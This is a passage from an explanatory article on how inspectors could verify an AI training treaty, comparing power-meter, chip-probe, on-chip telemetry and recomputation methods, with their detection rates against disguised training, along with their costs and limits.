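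A more basic problem is that a data centre may be allowed to do some training. A power meter can detect the rhythm of both a lawful run of 10²¹ FLOP and a banned one, and Kimpson and colleagues say that total energy use gives only a weak bound on a run's size. Some large batches of inference may also have a similar rhythm. The meter would be most useful at a site that had promised not to train at all.

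### A probe on the power cable

A sensor closer to the chip picks up more detail. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip doing training, inference or something else, such as sitting idle. They then trained a program to tell these three categories apart, using recordings from 17 language models. The program was right 97 per cent of the time when tested on models it had not encountered.

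They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The disguises slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. The program learned from three of the disguises and was tested on the fourth, with each left out in turn. It caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time, and the hardest between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. An added rule raised the rate for the hardest disguise to at least 98 per cent, but Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so the higher figure is not good evidence about disguises they have not thought of.

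The operator cannot easily falsify such a reading if the inspectors own the probe and protect it from tampering. But the inspectors need physical access to the servers and probably a continuous presence on site. The method has worked in a laboratory on one chip, which is too little evidence to tell how well it would work on thousands of chips of different types.

Inspectors with a list of declared jobs could also ask the narrower question of whether the current fits the job the operator says the chip was doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies this approach, also using measurements from an H200.

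Network taps would copy the data that chips send each other. In principle, inspectors could use this data to check that a group of chips carried out only the declared work. Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the method for analysing the copied data as unfinished research.

### Reports from the chips themselves

Nvidia's chips already measure their own power use, temperature, memory use and activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It missed about 1 per cent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work as training.

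A false-alarm rate of 3 per cent is too high to justify accusing anyone after one check. If inspectors checked 10,000 chips that were all serving customers, they could expect about 300 false alarms. Repeated checks would remove some of these, but if the program flags a lawful job once, it may well do so every time.

Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds devising disguises and improving the program to catch them. It caught an average of 95.2 per cent of training under unfamiliar disguises when the person hiding it did not know how the program worked. It caught between 43 and 87 per cent when that person did know. It detected at least 99.6 per cent of training on several chips at once, but the largest groups had only eight chips.

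The table compares the three experiments.

| | Building's power meter | Probe on one chip's cable | Chip's own readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Kimpson and colleagues | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari |
| Data | simulations | recordings from one H200 | 1,404 runs on nine models of chip |
| Undisguised work | at least 96% of training detected, 1% false alarms | 97% classified correctly | 97.6% correct on kinds of work the program had not been trained on |
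| Hardest disguise | 87% of runs caught within a day | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with the special rule | 43–87% caught |
| Access needed | a secure meter on the power supply | a secure probe on each chip | readings the operator cannot fake |

The results are encouraging, but the researchers are not entirely independent of the proposals they support. Kulp and Baker both worked on the six-layer proposal, and Rahman works at MIRI. The researchers also invented the disguises themselves. A government with a large budget and years to prepare might find better ones, so outside teams should try to defeat these methods before a treaty relies on them.

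The readings in the third experiment are useful only if they are genuine, and an operator who controls the software could replace them with readings from a lawful job. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a partial solution, in which a protected part of the chip measures the chip's activity and signs the result with a secret key. Inspectors can check the signature to confirm that the measurement came from that chip and has not been altered. They must still trust the chip's maker and be sure that the owner has not tampered with the hardware.

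The readings therefore exist today, but not in a form that rival governments could trust. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good protection for on-chip controls would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers might add it to existing chips within one or two more years, if inspectors were already tracking those chips.

### Recomputing samples of declared work

Inspectors can ask the operator what the chips computed and repeat some of that computation, rather than inferring the type of work from its side effects.

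1. The operator keeps a record of each piece of work, with the program, the model, the input, the output, the chips used and the time taken. For training, a record could cover the steps between two saved copies of the weights.
2. The operator gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of every record. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, so the operator cannot correct a false one later.
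3. Inspectors choose records at random.
4. A small group of computers that both sides have examined repeats the chosen work.
5. Inspectors compare the new output with the recorded one. They also check the time, because a correct output could come from a job that took one hour when the operator claimed two.

Suppose that 5 per cent of the records are false, that all records cover equal amounts of work, and that inspectors recognise every false record they check. Each check has a 95 per cent chance of picking a true record. The chance that 60 random checks find at least one false record is:

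1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95, or 95 per cent

Inspectors need very little computing power to check a data centre's records. If each record covers one hour of work by one chip, a data centre with 10,000 H100s produces 24 million records in 100 days. A hidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 700,000 chip-hours, or 2.9 per cent of the total, so inspectors who checked about 100 records at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding part of it.

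By the same reasoning, if all of China's 1.8 million H100-equivalents ran in declared data centres, inspectors would need about 18,500 checks over the same period. A hundred trusted chips could do these in about eight days. Checking work this way has a big advantage over counting chips, where an error of one in 6,000 could hide such a run. Real jobs would be harder to check, though, since work that needs 1,000 chips at once may be difficult to repeat on a small system.

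The calculation also depends heavily on inspectors recognising false records. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding one in the first example's 60 checks would fall from 95 to 78 per cent. Honest records can also fail a check, because computers round numbers after each operation, and chips that add the same numbers in a different order may get slightly different results. In a language model, a tiny difference can change one word and then every word after it. If 1 per cent of honest records failed to match for such reasons, 60 checks would produce at least one false alarm 45 per cent of the time. Inspectors therefore need software that gives repeatable results, or a reliable rule for how much difference to accept.

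Recomputation gives the most direct evidence of what a declared chip did, but it also needs the most access, because inspectors or their trusted computers must be able to use the program, the data and often the weights. Repeating a known piece of work is possible today, but Baker and colleagues still list as open problems how to spot code and data designed to pass a partial check, and how to estimate how long an efficient operator would need for a job.

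The records must also account for all the chips' time. A hidden run might be recorded as idle time, leaving inspectors no output to reproduce. Inspectors could compare the claimed idle hours with power meter readings, since a chip draws much more electricity when training than when idle. Recomputation and power measurements used together are therefore a much stronger check than either alone.

These calculations apply only to declared chips. Undeclared chips produce no records for the inspectors to sample, so no number of successful checks would rule out a training run in another building.

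### Trade secrets

Companies would have good reason to object to such inspections. An AI company's code and data are among its most valuable secrets, and the MIRI draft would give international staff supervised access to both for any run above 10²² FLOP and let them ask for copies of the model. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices from the site, but another article requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. A French company could reasonably worry that its methods would reach its American and Chinese competitors.

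Less intrusive methods could reduce this problem. A building's power meter does not record code or weights. The trusted computers used for recomputation could stay inside the data centre and report only whether the results matched. Both governments would need to be confident that the computers had no hidden way to leak data or fake a match.

Even physical measurements can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used such signals to recover the structure and weights of models. Inspectors can limit the risk by recording less detail. In the probe experiment, accuracy fell only slightly when the program used one measurement in every 256.

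Military data centres are the hardest case. The draft allows sensitive sites to rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less access. Governments would probably insist on this, but it would give them an obvious place to hide a banned training run.

### Cost

Even at $5 per chip-hour, the computing for 18,500 hour-long random checks would cost less than $100,000. Staff and equipment would cost much more, especially if every server needed a probe. But permanent inspectors are not unusual in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two in each commercial nuclear power plant.

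The largest cost could come from requiring chips to be off when nobody can verify their work. A 200 MW data centre costs about $6 billion. If its owner expected to use it for five years, each idle year would waste about $1.2 billion. The owner would have a strong incentive to help develop better monitoring, but also to lobby for weaker rules. A government might accept the expense if it seriously feared a catastrophe, but probably not if it mainly wanted to reassure a rival.

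### Training spread over many sites

Developers can train a model across several sites if the sites exchange results less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind described a method in which groups of chips exchanged results only once every 500 steps, with little loss of quality in small models. In the earlier example, a 45-second transfer every 500 one-second steps would add 9 per cent to the running time. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 6 per cent of the MIRI draft's ceiling.

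This weakens any method that relies on slow links. It is a smaller problem for recomputation, because every declared site still has to account for its own chips. Inspectors would need to combine records from all sites to calculate the size of the whole run.

Small undeclared sites are more worrying. The 290 chips needed for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could be split into 19 groups of no more than 16. Using them together would break the treaty, but each group would draw only about 22 kilowatts, far too little to be noticed from outside. The draft treaty would also ban research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities. This could slow the development of better methods, but those already published would still be available.

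### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use. The model writes many answers to a problem, and a program scores them. The developer's software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference and can take most of the computation, so the chips may behave for long periods much as they do when serving customers.

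The experiments provide little evidence about reinforcement learning. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded three kinds of training, none of which was reinforcement learning, and Rahman and Tajdari do not list it among their main types of training. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the regular rhythm of chips working in step, which may be absent during the long periods when the model generates answers.

The parties would also have to decide which computation counts towards the limit. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10²³ FLOP for reinforcement learning on a model from before the treaty, with 90 per cent of it used to generate answers. If all of this counts, the run is twice the limit. If only the computation used to adjust the weights counts, the total is 2 × 10²² FLOP, and the inspectors could approve the run. The draft's definition of training includes reinforcement learning but does not specify which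 total applies.

Inspectors could require each data centre to declare the fingerprint of every model it runs. A centre that only serves customers has no need to change a model's weights, so repeated changes would be suspicious. If the operator used undeclared weights, answers recomputed with the declared weights would not match the originals. But the centre's answers might also be sent elsewhere as ordinary text and help to train another model, even though the centre's records were accurate.

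*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that as training and inference become more alike, the distinction between them may no longer be a reliable basis for rules. The parties could then limit how much computing power a customer may use, whatever the purpose, much as the US rule on rented chips does. That would be easier to check but would also restrict many lawful services.
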